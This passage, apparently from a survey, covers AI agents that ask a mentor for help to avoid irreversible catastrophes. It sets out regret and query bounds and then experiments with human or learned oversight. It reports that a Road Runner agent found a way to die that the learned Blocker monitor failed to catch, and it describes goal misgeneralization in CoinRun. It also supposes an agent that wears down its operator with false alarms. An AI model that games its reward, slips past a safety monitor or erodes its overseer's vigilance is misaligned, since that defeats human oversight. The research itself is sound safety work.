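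The regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by this limit, where a mistake is an action that differs from the mentor's. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes roughly proportional to Tε. The proof can work with a sum of payoffs instead of a product, because lowering the payoffs from the mentor's to the agent's reduces their product by no more than it reduces their sum. The same bound therefore applies to the expected number of extra accidents when one accident doesn't end the run.

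An agent that checks for familiarity asks the mentor only a limited number of times. If the policy's proposal was wrong, the query coincides with a mistake, and Hedge already limits the number of mistakes. If the proposal was right, the new input must be more than ε^(1/n) away from every remembered input with the same mentor action, or the agent would not have asked. At that spacing, a bounded space fits only about Dⁿ/ε points, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs.

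A small ε makes each mistake cheaper, but the agent then asks more often. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives their main theorem. Let d be the VC or Littlestone dimension. Up to a constant factor, the bounds are

expected regret: (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

expected queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ)

In the Littlestone case, the bounds do not depend on σ. With more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action to learn whether the mentor would take that action, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

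### What the bounds amount to for a million steps

Suppose first that one number describes each situation, so n = 1, and that L = 1. Then ε is 0.0001, and the agent queries at random on about one step in ten. Ignoring logarithms and constants, it makes 100,000 queries and about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, which gives a regret of 0.01.

When ten numbers describe each input (n = 10), the random queries alone take up 72% of the million steps. The distance within which an input counts as familiar grows to 0.27, so each mistake may add a risk of 0.27. The regret bound is about 0.5. Lowering it to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps, and the agent would still ask for help on a tenth of them. Descriptions of real situations, such as camera images, contain far more than ten numbers.

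The omitted factors matter too. For the referral policies with n = 1 and d = 1, the list may need 410,000 policies, which raises Hedge's bound on mistakes from 100 to 2,600 and the regret bound to at least 0.26. For a class with d = 5, the list could have 10²⁸ entries, far too many for a computer to go through at every step. Plaut and colleagues name this computing time as one of their open problems.

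In one dimension, a simpler algorithm from the same paper does better. It divides the line into buckets of width 1/g, asks the mentor once in each bucket it enters, and repeats the answer there. After T/g steps in a bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again on entering a half that contains no earlier query. The agent can be wrong only in buckets where the mentor's decision changes, and there are few of these. If the mentor's decision is constant on each of K stretches of the line, the algorithm makes at most (D + 4) × g queries, and its regret is at most 2LKT/g².

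For the referral policies, K is 2. With g = 20,000, the agent makes at most 100,000 queries in a million steps and its regret is at most 0.01, with every constant included this time. These bounds hold for arbitrary inputs even though the class has infinite Littlestone dimension, and the agent doesn't need to know the class. So a problem that is unlearnable in standard online learning can be learnable with a mentor and local generalization. It is an open question whether finite VC dimension is always enough when the inputs are arbitrary.

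### When actions determine what comes next

This model compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets, so it doesn't count the harm of having steered into a worse situation. It also doesn't require the agent to achieve anything beyond avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore ended the 2024 paper with the open question of whether, in Markov decision processes where some actions are irreversible and the agent gets only one attempt, without discounting, there is an algorithm whose regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than T.

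In 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered yes, under certain assumptions. The environment may have infinitely many states, some unreachable from others, and nobody resets the agent. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when each runs separately from the same starting state. In Kosoy's two-worlds example, an agent that takes the fatal action on the first step has a regret of T − 1 if its mentor never takes it.

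The agent observes the full state but doesn't use the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Local generalization now applies to the next state. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, the probability that the next state falls in any set may change by at most L times the distance. The final theorem doesn't assume local generalization for rewards. As before, the agent must know a learnable class that contains the mentor's policy.

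The smoothness assumption is more restrictive in this setting. In the VC case, no set of next states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed reference distribution. If an action is certain to lead to a particular state, the reference distribution must give that state a probability of at least σ. With σ = 0.01, there can be at most a hundred such states. In most deterministic worlds, the designer therefore needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which rules out even the simple class of referral policies.

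The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

1. Start with a learner that sees the mentor's action on every step. To save queries, ask at random with probability k/T on each step and let the learner learn from those steps only. The queried steps are a random sample, so the number of mistakes over the whole run is at most about T/k times the number the learner makes on k steps. With a Littlestone dimension of d, the learner makes at most d mistakes on those k steps.
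2. Add the familiarity check, with a distance threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)). This limits the extra risk from each mistake, as in the 2024 algorithm.
3. Run the same algorithm, unchanged, in the Markov decision process. If the total extra risk in step 2 is at most R, the agent loses at most about T × R in reward.

The last reduction relies on a limit on how far the agent's situation can drift from the mentor's. Each mistake slightly changes the probabilities of the states that follow. If one treats these probabilities as payoffs, the second reduction limits how far the probability of being in any given set of states, such as the set of all traps, can shift over the whole run. At any given time, the agent is therefore at most R more likely than the mentor to be in a trap, and the drift reduces its reward by at most R per step. The argument has to cover every set of states with a single run of the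 agent, and it can because the agent never sees the payoffs.

Over a million steps with n = 1, L = 1 and d = 3, setting k = T^(3/4) gives about 31,600 random queries. The agent makes at most 95 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.001, so R is about 0.095. The agent loses at most about 95,000 of a possible million units of reward.

In general, the regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to the factors L, d log T, 1/σ and Dⁿ. For n = 10 and a million steps, this is about 534,000, which makes the regret bound almost useless. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n. If the agent's only task is to avoid catastrophe, the 2025 algorithm makes fewer queries than the 2024 one but has a looser safety bound. For n = 1 and a million steps, it makes about 32,000 queries instead of 100,000, and its regret bound is 0.03 instead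 of 0.01, ignoring logarithms and constants.

The theorem answers the open question only for performance relative to the mentor. The agent tries to predict what the mentor would do and never learns which actions lead to high reward, so nothing in the design helps it improve on the mentor. Kosoy's agent improves on a poor mentor, but its guarantee requires a finite number of hypotheses and states. With finitely many states, an agent with enough time can ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues argue that real agents never meet exactly the same state twice, so they must carry over knowledge from similar states.

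They describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use, because it needs a large list of policies and a perfect measure of distance between states. Deciding reliably whether a situation is unfamiliar is a major open problem in machine learning. They suggest that the agent could start with recorded examples instead of having to cover the whole space with queries. The agent also learns nothing from its own bad experiences, whereas a person who has had serious food poisoning is more careful afterwards.

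### Other designs without a prior

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner ask for a different kind of help. When it needs to, the learner specifies a policy and requests a rollout, which shows what happens when that policy runs from the current state. In a large class of environments with irreversible actions, the algorithm's regret grows as √T, and the rollouts contain only on the order of log T transitions. In small grid worlds, it did better than R-MAX and another standard optimistic exploration method.

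These rates are much better than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but the bounds include a factor that depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues note that in the worst case, this factor makes both the regret and the number of rollouts proportional to T. The bound also grows with the number of states, which must be finite. In their own model, their bounds hold however bad the worst action is, as long as local generalization holds.

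Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimate from experience which actions are irreversible, without asking anyone. If one state always comes before another in the recorded runs, their method treats the move from the first to the second as irreversible. The idea has a theoretical basis but no regret bound.

Providing a mentor for every deployed system may also be too expensive, or the mentor may be unavailable when the agent needs one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. On each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy earns a positive reward at the origin, which stands for familiar conditions, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent learns the reward of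 committing only when it commits.

They prove that an agent has to be cautious from the start. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus L times the distance from the origin. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't always help. Suppose there are T steps, every input lies at distance T, and committing earns 1 in one case and 1 − LT in another. An agent that never commits loses T in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. As in Kosoy's two-worlds example, the agent has no evidence about which case it is in before it acts, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

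Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each of them until the results show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful. This is the opposite of asking first. The agent makes mistakes, but a mistake inside the ball costs at most about L × ln T, which is 14 for a million steps with L = 1. Up to constants that depend on L and on the noise in the rewards, the regret is at most

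T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × the probability that an input falls outside the ball

This bound is sublinear whenever the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it guarantees little over realistic numbers of steps. With n = 1 and a million steps, its first term alone is 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstains can lose at most one million. Even if the constants are 1, the bound improves on always abstaining only beyond about 25 million steps.

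The approach also needs an action that is safe in every situation. A car at speed or a surgeon in the middle of an operation doesn't have one. Other methods without a mentor have comparable requirements. Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024) guarantee that their agents satisfy initially unknown safety constraints, but the agents must start with a policy that satisfies those constraints by some margin. The agents must also be reset regularly and be able to observe the safety costs.

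Liaw and Plaut concede that no error in their model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million steps, but an agent could make up for it in a run of a trillion. They suggest that later work could consider traps instead.

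## Experiments with trained agents that ask for help

Plaut and colleagues' familiarity check needs a reliable measure of distance, which nobody has for game screens or camera images. Researchers who train agents on images usually let a neural network choose the actions, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. The agent asks for help when a number computed from the network crosses a threshold. No theorem guarantees that these rules keep the agent safe, so the evidence for them is experimental.

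### What constant watching costs

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested the mentor's veto on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly enough for a person to check every action the agent proposed. The person blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

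An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A person can prevent each of these at the last moment. The researchers left out catastrophes caused by errors made hundreds of frames earlier.

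Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Another agent received the penalties, but nobody blocked its actions once the initial supervision ended. It never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Unlike the learners in the theorems, a neural network can forget what it has learned as it continues to train.

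In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The first Blocker mostly prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it, and the Blocker did not react. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, the retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20. They found the flaw only because the agent had already died this way many times.

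Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per decision × observations per attempted catastrophe × number of attempts the Blocker must see

In Pong, human supervision took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). The agent was still clumsy and made these attempts often. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days, so a more careful agent takes longer to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

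They suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, and added that the rule for calling must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, reduced the human effort by having the agent call for rescue. In their simulated robot tasks, the agent can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. A network learns to estimate whether the agent can still recover from its present state, and the agent calls a person when it seems unable to. The person resets the scene and labels some of the states that led up to the call. Because the agent is stuck in every state after the fall and in none before it, repeatedly halving the recording finds the moment of the fall with about 17 labels for a recording of 100,000 steps.

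On difficult object-handling tasks, the agent needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier algorithms. However, it has to get stuck before it can learn to recognize being stuck, so the method suits only accidents that a person can reverse. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's theorem limits the reward the policy can lose to about 20,000 times the network's largest error in estimating reversibility. Since the total attainable reward is 100, this bound is informative only if the error is below half a percentage point in every state.

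### Signals that missed the danger

To ask for help in time, an agent needs a signal that rises before it makes a mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests several such signals on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent earned full reward by learning to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. This failure, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, is called goal misgeneralization. The mentor was another network, trained with the coin in varying places.

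Five of the signals used the agent's own action probabilities. With one, for example, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a probability below a threshold. With any of the five, the agent reached the coin more often than without help, even if it asked very rarely. But all five did clearly worse than asking equally often at random times. The agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it first met the coin.

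The thresholds help explain this. Trinh and colleagues set them from the signals' values in training, so that a 20% threshold would have triggered a query on 20% of training steps. The same threshold also triggered a query on almost exactly 20% of steps in the changed levels. If the signals had detected that these levels were unfamiliar, the agent should have asked far more often.

The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD. It learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags inputs that land far from that point, much as the distance rule flags inputs far from remembered ones. Applied to the raw image, the detector barely improved on the five signals. Applied to the agent's internal features (the network's summary of the image), it did about as well as asking at random. Its queries still showed no connection with the appearance of the coin.

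To find out whether any rule could do better, Trinh and colleagues trained a network to decide when to hand over to the mentor, using the changed levels themselves, an advantage a real agent would not have. With the image as input, the network asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and the agent and mentor together scored higher than the mentor alone. With the agent's internal features as input, the network asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

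The researchers conclude that the features probably contain no trace of the coin, because the agent never had to notice it. If so, no rule that uses only these features can recognise a misplaced coin. Local generalization, the assumption behind Plaut and colleagues' bounds, requires situations that need different actions to be far apart. Training for reward can remove this distance, because the network need not represent differences that never affected its reward.

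Random asking did well in CoinRun because it spread the queries over the whole level, and the mentor could steer the agent to the coin from many places. But like Clouse's uniform rule, it does not depend on how dangerous a state is, so an agent that asked infrequently would usually not ask before entering a trap that closes in a single step.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, who include Plaut, extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. These include grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. The agent masters its training tasks alone, then faces altered tasks with a mentor it has never worked with. Its score is its reward minus a penalty for each query, averaged over several penalty sizes, up to one at which an agent that always asks earns about zero.

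Setting a threshold for unseen conditions is difficult, so the researchers simulated the situation, using a weakened copy of the agent, trained on fewer tasks, as the novice and the full agent as the mentor. They kept the threshold that worked best in this simulation. Using the real test conditions to choose the threshold improved the results only slightly in most environments.

Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in the same way, again beat more complex rules in several environments. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, which is roughly what chance would produce among 23 methods, so the ranking gives little reason to prefer any of them. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities did better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, unlike in CoinRun. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple rules are often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves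 and not how the world looks. To rely on this, a designer would have to know in advance which kind of change to expect.

The candidate rules still did much worse than a rule trained on the test tasks with the mentor present. Networks trained that way did substantially better than the candidate rules in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, these networks did better when they saw the raw observation than when they saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities, which fits the finding about the coin. All the mentors were programs and every episode ended in a reset, so none of these results measures protection from irreversible harm.

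### Help that ends with training

Other researchers give the agent a mentor only while it learns and limit the number of queries. Their main aim is usually faster learning. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes asking when learning progress stalls. This signal doesn't detect danger, since an agent may be making excellent progress as it approaches an unseen trap.

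*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sahir, İlhan and colleagues, 2022) let agents in five Atari games ask a mentor for advice when they were uncertain. A second network measured uncertainty by evaluating each situation 100 times with random parts of the network switched off. The more the results varied, the more uncertain the agent was. When the query budget ran out, a network that imitated the mentor could answer instead. The researchers were surprised that their method did not outperform an earlier one, in which the agent asked when its imitation of the mentor was uncertain.

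Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car asks a rule-based driving program for help when either of two measures is high. The first is how much several copies of part of its network disagree about the situation, which indicates unfamiliarity. The second is how widely the worst predicted outcomes of the intended action vary, which indicates risk even in familiar places, such as a junction with a blocked view.

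After a query, the car follows the mentor for five steps and must then act alone for at least five. When the car took advice for only one step at a time, it did no better than an agent trained without a mentor, probably because a single step shows little of a manoeuvre. The table gives the share of successful crossings after training, when the mentor was no longer available.

| Share of training steps on which advice was allowed | Traffic at 75% of the maximum | Traffic at the maximum |
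|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |

With the largest budget, the car did worse than an agent that had never had help, which the researchers attribute to the car relying too much on the mentor. The best setting reduced failures, which include collisions, leaving the road and running out of time, from 33% to 26% in lighter traffic and from 44% to 39% in heavier traffic. The gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and a car that fails a quarter of its crossings is far from safe.

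The threshold for asking was a percentile of the car's own recent uncertainty, so if every junction became equally dangerous, the car would soon treat that level of danger as normal. The mentor could see every vehicle, including those hidden from the car's sensors, so the car could not always see the reason for the advice.

In another test, the trained car had no mentor and instead braked to a stop whenever its risk signal exceeded the 90th percentile of values recorded in advance. Its success rate in the lighter traffic rose to 76%. Stopping served as the safe default action that Liaw and Plaut's model assumes.

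A program can easily answer at every step, but it may be a poor mentor. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of using an imperfect controller on four simulated tasks, with 50 to 100 training runs per method and task. In one task, an aircraft has to fly in a circle, and a crash ends the attempt. The maximum score is 10,000. Agents that learned alone scored about −6,100, while agents with access to a simple controller scored between 3,200 and 9,650.

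None of the five methods was best in every case. The most successful one let the controller fly for the first part of training and then switched to the agent, but its performance also dropped the most when the researchers made the controller worse. On another task, where the controller was already nearly as good as an agent trained alone, some methods that used it did slightly worse than learning without it.

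In Berthelot and colleagues' own method, several networks score the controller's action and the agent's. The method takes the lowest score for each action, subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the networks, and usually picks the action with the higher result. On the aircraft task, it scored about 6,200 after 300,000 steps, against about 4,300 for a version that used Thompson sampling. The pessimistic scoring contributed more to the method's success than the randomness in the choice. This finding supports the idea behind Cohen and Hutter's agent, but the method lacks their guarantee, because a few networks can all be wrong about something none of them was trained on.

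### Robots and human attention

Robot researchers often let the person decide when to step in. *When and What to Teach* (2026) describes three imitation-learning methods. SafeDAgger asks for help when it predicts that it will deviate from the expert, ThriftyDAgger keeps to a set budget of interventions, and HG-DAgger lets the human decide. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning method for robots, also relies on an operator who watches throughout and takes over with a hand controller.

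*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human intervention a real robot arm needed on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. Under the HIL-SERL method, the human intervention rate averaged 54% and reached 77% for the towel. Two methods with more automation averaged 14% and 19%. The paper's own system averaged 0.77%, and the robot succeeded in 89.7% of attempts, compared with 83.7% under HIL-SERL.

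The system replaces most of the human help with two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a recorded successful demonstration, and the other is a program that combines ready-made movements. Another network learns when to use each helper and when to let the agent act alone. Its reward is the task's reward minus a penalty for each use of a helper and for long actions, so it learns to call for help when that raises the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty. The reward does not distinguish harmless failures from damaging ones.

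The system regularly withholds help for a while and checks how closely the arm follows the demonstrated path, because otherwise it might keep choosing a reliable helper and never detect that the agent had improved. If the arm strays too far, the trial ends early and the next one is shorter. This is a sensible way to measure competence when a person can pick up whatever the robot drops, but near a trap, the agent could fall in while help is withheld.

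The figure of 0.77% also overstates how much human effort is saved. A person can still override the robot as a last safeguard, but none of the automatic rules determines when that is necessary. For the safeguard to work, somebody has to keep watching, even if they rarely touch the controls.

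## What the guarantees assume about the mentor, the world and the reward

None of these trained agents has a guarantee. The table compares what the four designs with guarantees assume about the mentor, the world and the reward. For the distance-based agent of Plaut and colleagues, it describes the 2025 version, because the 2024 version limits only the risk of catastrophe. T is the number of steps, n is how many numbers describe a state, and γ is the discount factor.

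| | Mentee | Delegative reinforcement learning | Pessimistic agent | Distance-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Every computable one | A finite list of Markov decision processes with finitely many states | Any countable class, if real rewards stay above a positive minimum | Markov decision processes, even with infinitely many states, if similar states allow the same actions |
| Mentor | Any policy among the hypotheses | Sane: never enters a trap, and sometimes takes a long-run optimal action | Any policy among the hypotheses | A deterministic policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn |
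| Guarantee | Matches the mentor in the limit | Regret against the best policy shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Matches the mentor in the limit, and is probably never the first to cause an unprecedented event | Loses at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in reward against the mentor |
| Queries | Probability tends to 0, at no known rate | Number grows at most as (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Probability tends to 0, at no known rate | Number grows at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
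| Can a computer run it? | Only approximately, in small worlds | Yes, for short lists of small worlds | Only approximately, for very simple classes | In principle, but it needs a huge list of policies and exact distances |

### A mentor who never slips

Kosoy requires that the mentor's probability of entering a trap be exactly zero in every state. Human mentors make mistakes, and a single one can make Kosoy's algorithm permanently reject the true hypothesis. In the furnace example, the "high" setting is either the best one or a trap that the technician never uses. Suppose it is a trap, but cracks the furnace only one time in ten. The agent asks, the technician turns the knob to "high" by mistake, and the furnace doesn't crack. The hypothesis that "high" is a trap gave the technician's choice a probability of zero, so its posterior falls to zero. From then on the agent uses "high" without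 asking, and the furnace has a 35% chance of surviving the next ten steps.

Giving slips a small probability in the hypotheses doesn't help, because the algorithm treats all probabilities above zero the same. A designer could replace zero with a threshold, but Kosoy's proof doesn't cover that change.

The pessimistic agent copes better with this slip. It keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the mentor, so it learns whether "high" is safe only from the result, not from the technician's choice. If the agent gave equal probability to "cracks one time in ten" and "never cracks", one use without a crack lowers the first to 47%. A 95% pessimistic agent still plans for a one-in-ten chance of a crack. In Mentee, the same separation meant that the agent learned nothing when the mentor avoided a switch.

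Kosoy's definition also treats even a tiny permanent loss of achievable reward as a trap. If scratching a lens lowers the best reward a robot can ever earn from 0.9 to 0.899999, a mentor who sometimes risks the scratch does not count as sane. Kosoy's later work on catastrophes relaxes this by letting the mentor lose long-run value slowly in dangerous states.

The distance-based agent's theorem holds even if the mentor is unsafe, but it tells us little about safety unless the mentor is safe. Suppose the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Its chance of avoiding one over ten million steps is about 0.005%. An agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe then has a regret of only 0.00005, so low regret doesn't show that the agent is safe.

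Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such person exists. They add that their bounds include rates, so one can still calculate how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. Over 100,000 steps, the same mentor survives with 90% probability, and an agent with a regret of 0.02 survives with 88% probability.

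### Taking over in the middle

In the theory of Mentee and the pessimistic agent, the mentor's policy takes the whole history as its input, as though the mentor knew every action and observation since the first step. A person who joins at step 40,000 knows much less. Plaut and colleagues, for example, imagine a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky situations, but that doctor did not make the incision and may not know why the system chose it.

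The mentor may also lose control partway through a routine. Suppose Mentee's query probability stays at 0.2 and the mentor starts a five-step routine. The probability that the mentor also carries out the remaining four steps is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. On steps when it doesn't query, Mentee follows its own plan, which may not fit with a half-finished routine. Similarly, Abouelazm and colleagues found that advice lasting a single step was no better than none for their simulated car.

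Kosoy's agent handles interruptions better. If the mentor opens a bypass valve, the next state has an open valve, and the agent takes an action there by itself only if the mentor might take that action under every surviving hypothesis. This works if the state records everything that matters. If the mentor has promised a colleague to close the valve within a minute, but the state contains only valve positions, the agent may leave the valve open.

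A different answer is to keep the agent out of situations that the mentor would not have reached. The 2025 proof by Plaut and colleagues splits the regret into two parts by adding and subtracting one quantity, the reward the mentor would earn by acting in the agent's states:

regret = (mentor's reward in the mentor's states − mentor's reward in the agent's states) + (mentor's reward in the agent's states − agent's reward in the agent's states)

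The first bracket measures how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the second measures how much worse its actions are. Most of the proof goes into bounding the first. In the earlier example with one-dimensional states and a million steps, any set of states is at most 9.5 percentage points more likely for the agent than for the mentor. So at any given moment, the agent has at most a 9.5% chance of being in a state the mentor would never have reached.

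The agent has this protection because it imitates its mentor. The other three designs can outperform their mentor, and an agent that does so will often reach situations the mentor has never seen. Kosoy's theorem assumes that the mentor stays sane even there, because the definition of sanity covers every state in the model.

### People who tire, learn and can be influenced

All four designs assume the mentor follows one fixed policy, but they differ in what that policy may depend on. For Mentee and the pessimistic agent, it may depend on the whole history. A technician who grows careless after eight hours, or who learns from past accidents, still follows a fixed policy as long as the history shows how long the shift has lasted and which accidents happened. The agent only needs to have that policy among its hypotheses.

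In Kosoy's model, the mentor's choice may be random but can depend only on the present state. The distance-based agent needs a mentor who always does the same thing in the same state. If fatigue changes what the mentor does, one can try adding it to the state description, but every added number weakens the bounds. For T = 1,000,000 steps, going from n = 1 number to n = 2 raises T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) from about 32,000 to 100,000. The agent would also have to measure the fatigue.

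Plaut and colleagues' result on Markov decision processes relies on some policy in the agent's class predicting the mentor perfectly. If the mentor is a radiologist who refers a patient on Monday and leaves an identical case alone on Tuesday, no policy in the class predicts both answers. Some algorithms tolerate such contradictions, but they typically make on the order of √T more mistakes than the best policy in the class, which Plaut and colleagues say is too many for their result.

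The agent may also change the mentor. Suppose an agent that runs a plant sets off so many false alarms in its first months that the operator stops reacting to alarms. The theorems on Mentee and the pessimistic agent compare the agent's performance with what the mentor would achieve from now on, given everything that has happened. The operator now does worse, so the agent can do worse too and still satisfy the theorems, even if it has made the operator useless.

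Kosoy's corrupted states partly address the problem of unreliable mentors by treating the deception of a mentor as a trap that a sane mentor would have avoided beforehand. This works if there is a recognisable step at which the mentor's advice becomes unreliable, but there may be no such step when an operator gradually loses interest after many false alarms.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

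Three of the designs need realizability for the world as well as for the mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the class of world-models is large enough, for instance if it contains every world-model that a computer could approximate step by step. But nobody can compute a posterior over such a class. Plaut and colleagues note that a finite list of possible worlds makes the calculation feasible, though in many real applications it is unrealistic to expect the list to include the true world.

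Even a very large class of models can leave out the true world. For their safety theorem, Cohen and Hutter use all the models that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. If the world contains a second agent running the same algorithm, simulating that world means simulating an agent that goes through all those models. This generally takes longer than the limits allow, so the true world falls outside the class.

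Suppose an agent considers two world-models of a pump, one in which it fails on 10% of starts and one in which it fails on 30%. The true rate is 18%. A start without a failure favours the 10% model by a factor of 9 to 7, and a failure favours the 30% model by a factor of 3. With 18 failures in every hundred starts, the evidence favours the 10% model in the long run, so its posterior tends to 1, even though its failure rate is little more than half the true one. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because however close to 1 the pessimism level is, the 30% model eventually drops out of the set, and the agent then plans as if the pump failed on only 10% of starts.

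Kosoy's later reply is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst result within that set. For example, a hypothesis might be that the pump's failure rate is between 10% and 30% and may vary. The true rate lies in this range, but no single model in the agent's list has to match it. Evidence can still rule out a different range, such as 50% to 70%. However, the agent plans for a rate of 30%, so it may avoid the pump when using it would be worthwhile. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but makes the agent more cautious.

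The distance-based agent needs local generalization instead of a world-model. Plaut and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research in psychology and education, in which people transfer what they have learned between similar situations. They also argue that detecting unfamiliar situations, though far from trivial, is easier than finding the right way to describe them.

Local generalization restricts the mentor too. Suppose a radiologist judges spots of every size correctly, except those between 3.20 and 3.21 mm. If she misses a cancer at 3.205 mm, the decision she makes at 3.22 mm would have been far better for that spot. The two decisions differ greatly in risk although the spots are almost the same size, so local generalization fails. The agent may then copy her error to neighbouring sizes that she would have judged correctly. Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization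 follows from an ordinary continuity condition on the risk if the mentor is optimal. With a fallible mentor, one has to assume it separately.

### Rewards that leave something out

In Kosoy's 2019 theorem, all hypotheses share one reward function, which the agent knows. Suppose the reward depends only on the furnace's output, and "high" gives the most output without cracking the furnace. The technician never uses "high" because it pollutes a river, but the pollution doesn't affect the reward.

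The four agents respond differently:

- Mentee may use "high" if it expects more output, since it doesn't ask whether the technician has a reason for avoiding the setting.
- Kosoy's agent sees answer after answer without a "high" and, as in the earlier example, settles for "medium". It does the right thing for the wrong reason, because it takes the technician's scruples as evidence that the setting cracks the furnace.
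- A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never uses "high", because the mentor never does. But if the technician once uses it for an hour during an emergency, the precedent exists, and the agent may run the furnace on "high" all day.
- The distance-based agent copies the technician and uses "high" only when it mispredicts what she would do.

The distance-based agent does not use rewards, so incorrect rewards cannot affect its behavior. The 2025 theorem therefore holds at once for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including one that accounts for the river correctly. Under any of these functions, the agent does almost as well as the technician if it runs for long enough.

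A different approach is to ask people about the reward itself. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), the system asks its designer to choose between several reward functions. Plaut and colleagues list the paper among works that combine Bayesian inference with asking for help. The system assumes that the designer tends to choose a function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, and it uses each choice to update its beliefs about what the designer really wants. It asks the questions it expects to learn the most from.

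For the furnace, the system might ask the designer to choose between two reward functions, "output only" and "output minus a penalty for dirty water". It learns from the answer only if the two functions lead to different behaviour, so it should ask about a setting where the water matters. A question with two possible answers gives at most one bit, so choosing among a thousand equally likely reward functions takes about ten questions. The designer can compare two mediocre alternatives without having to demonstrate the best behaviour. But if the system can't represent dirty water, none of its questions will be about the river.

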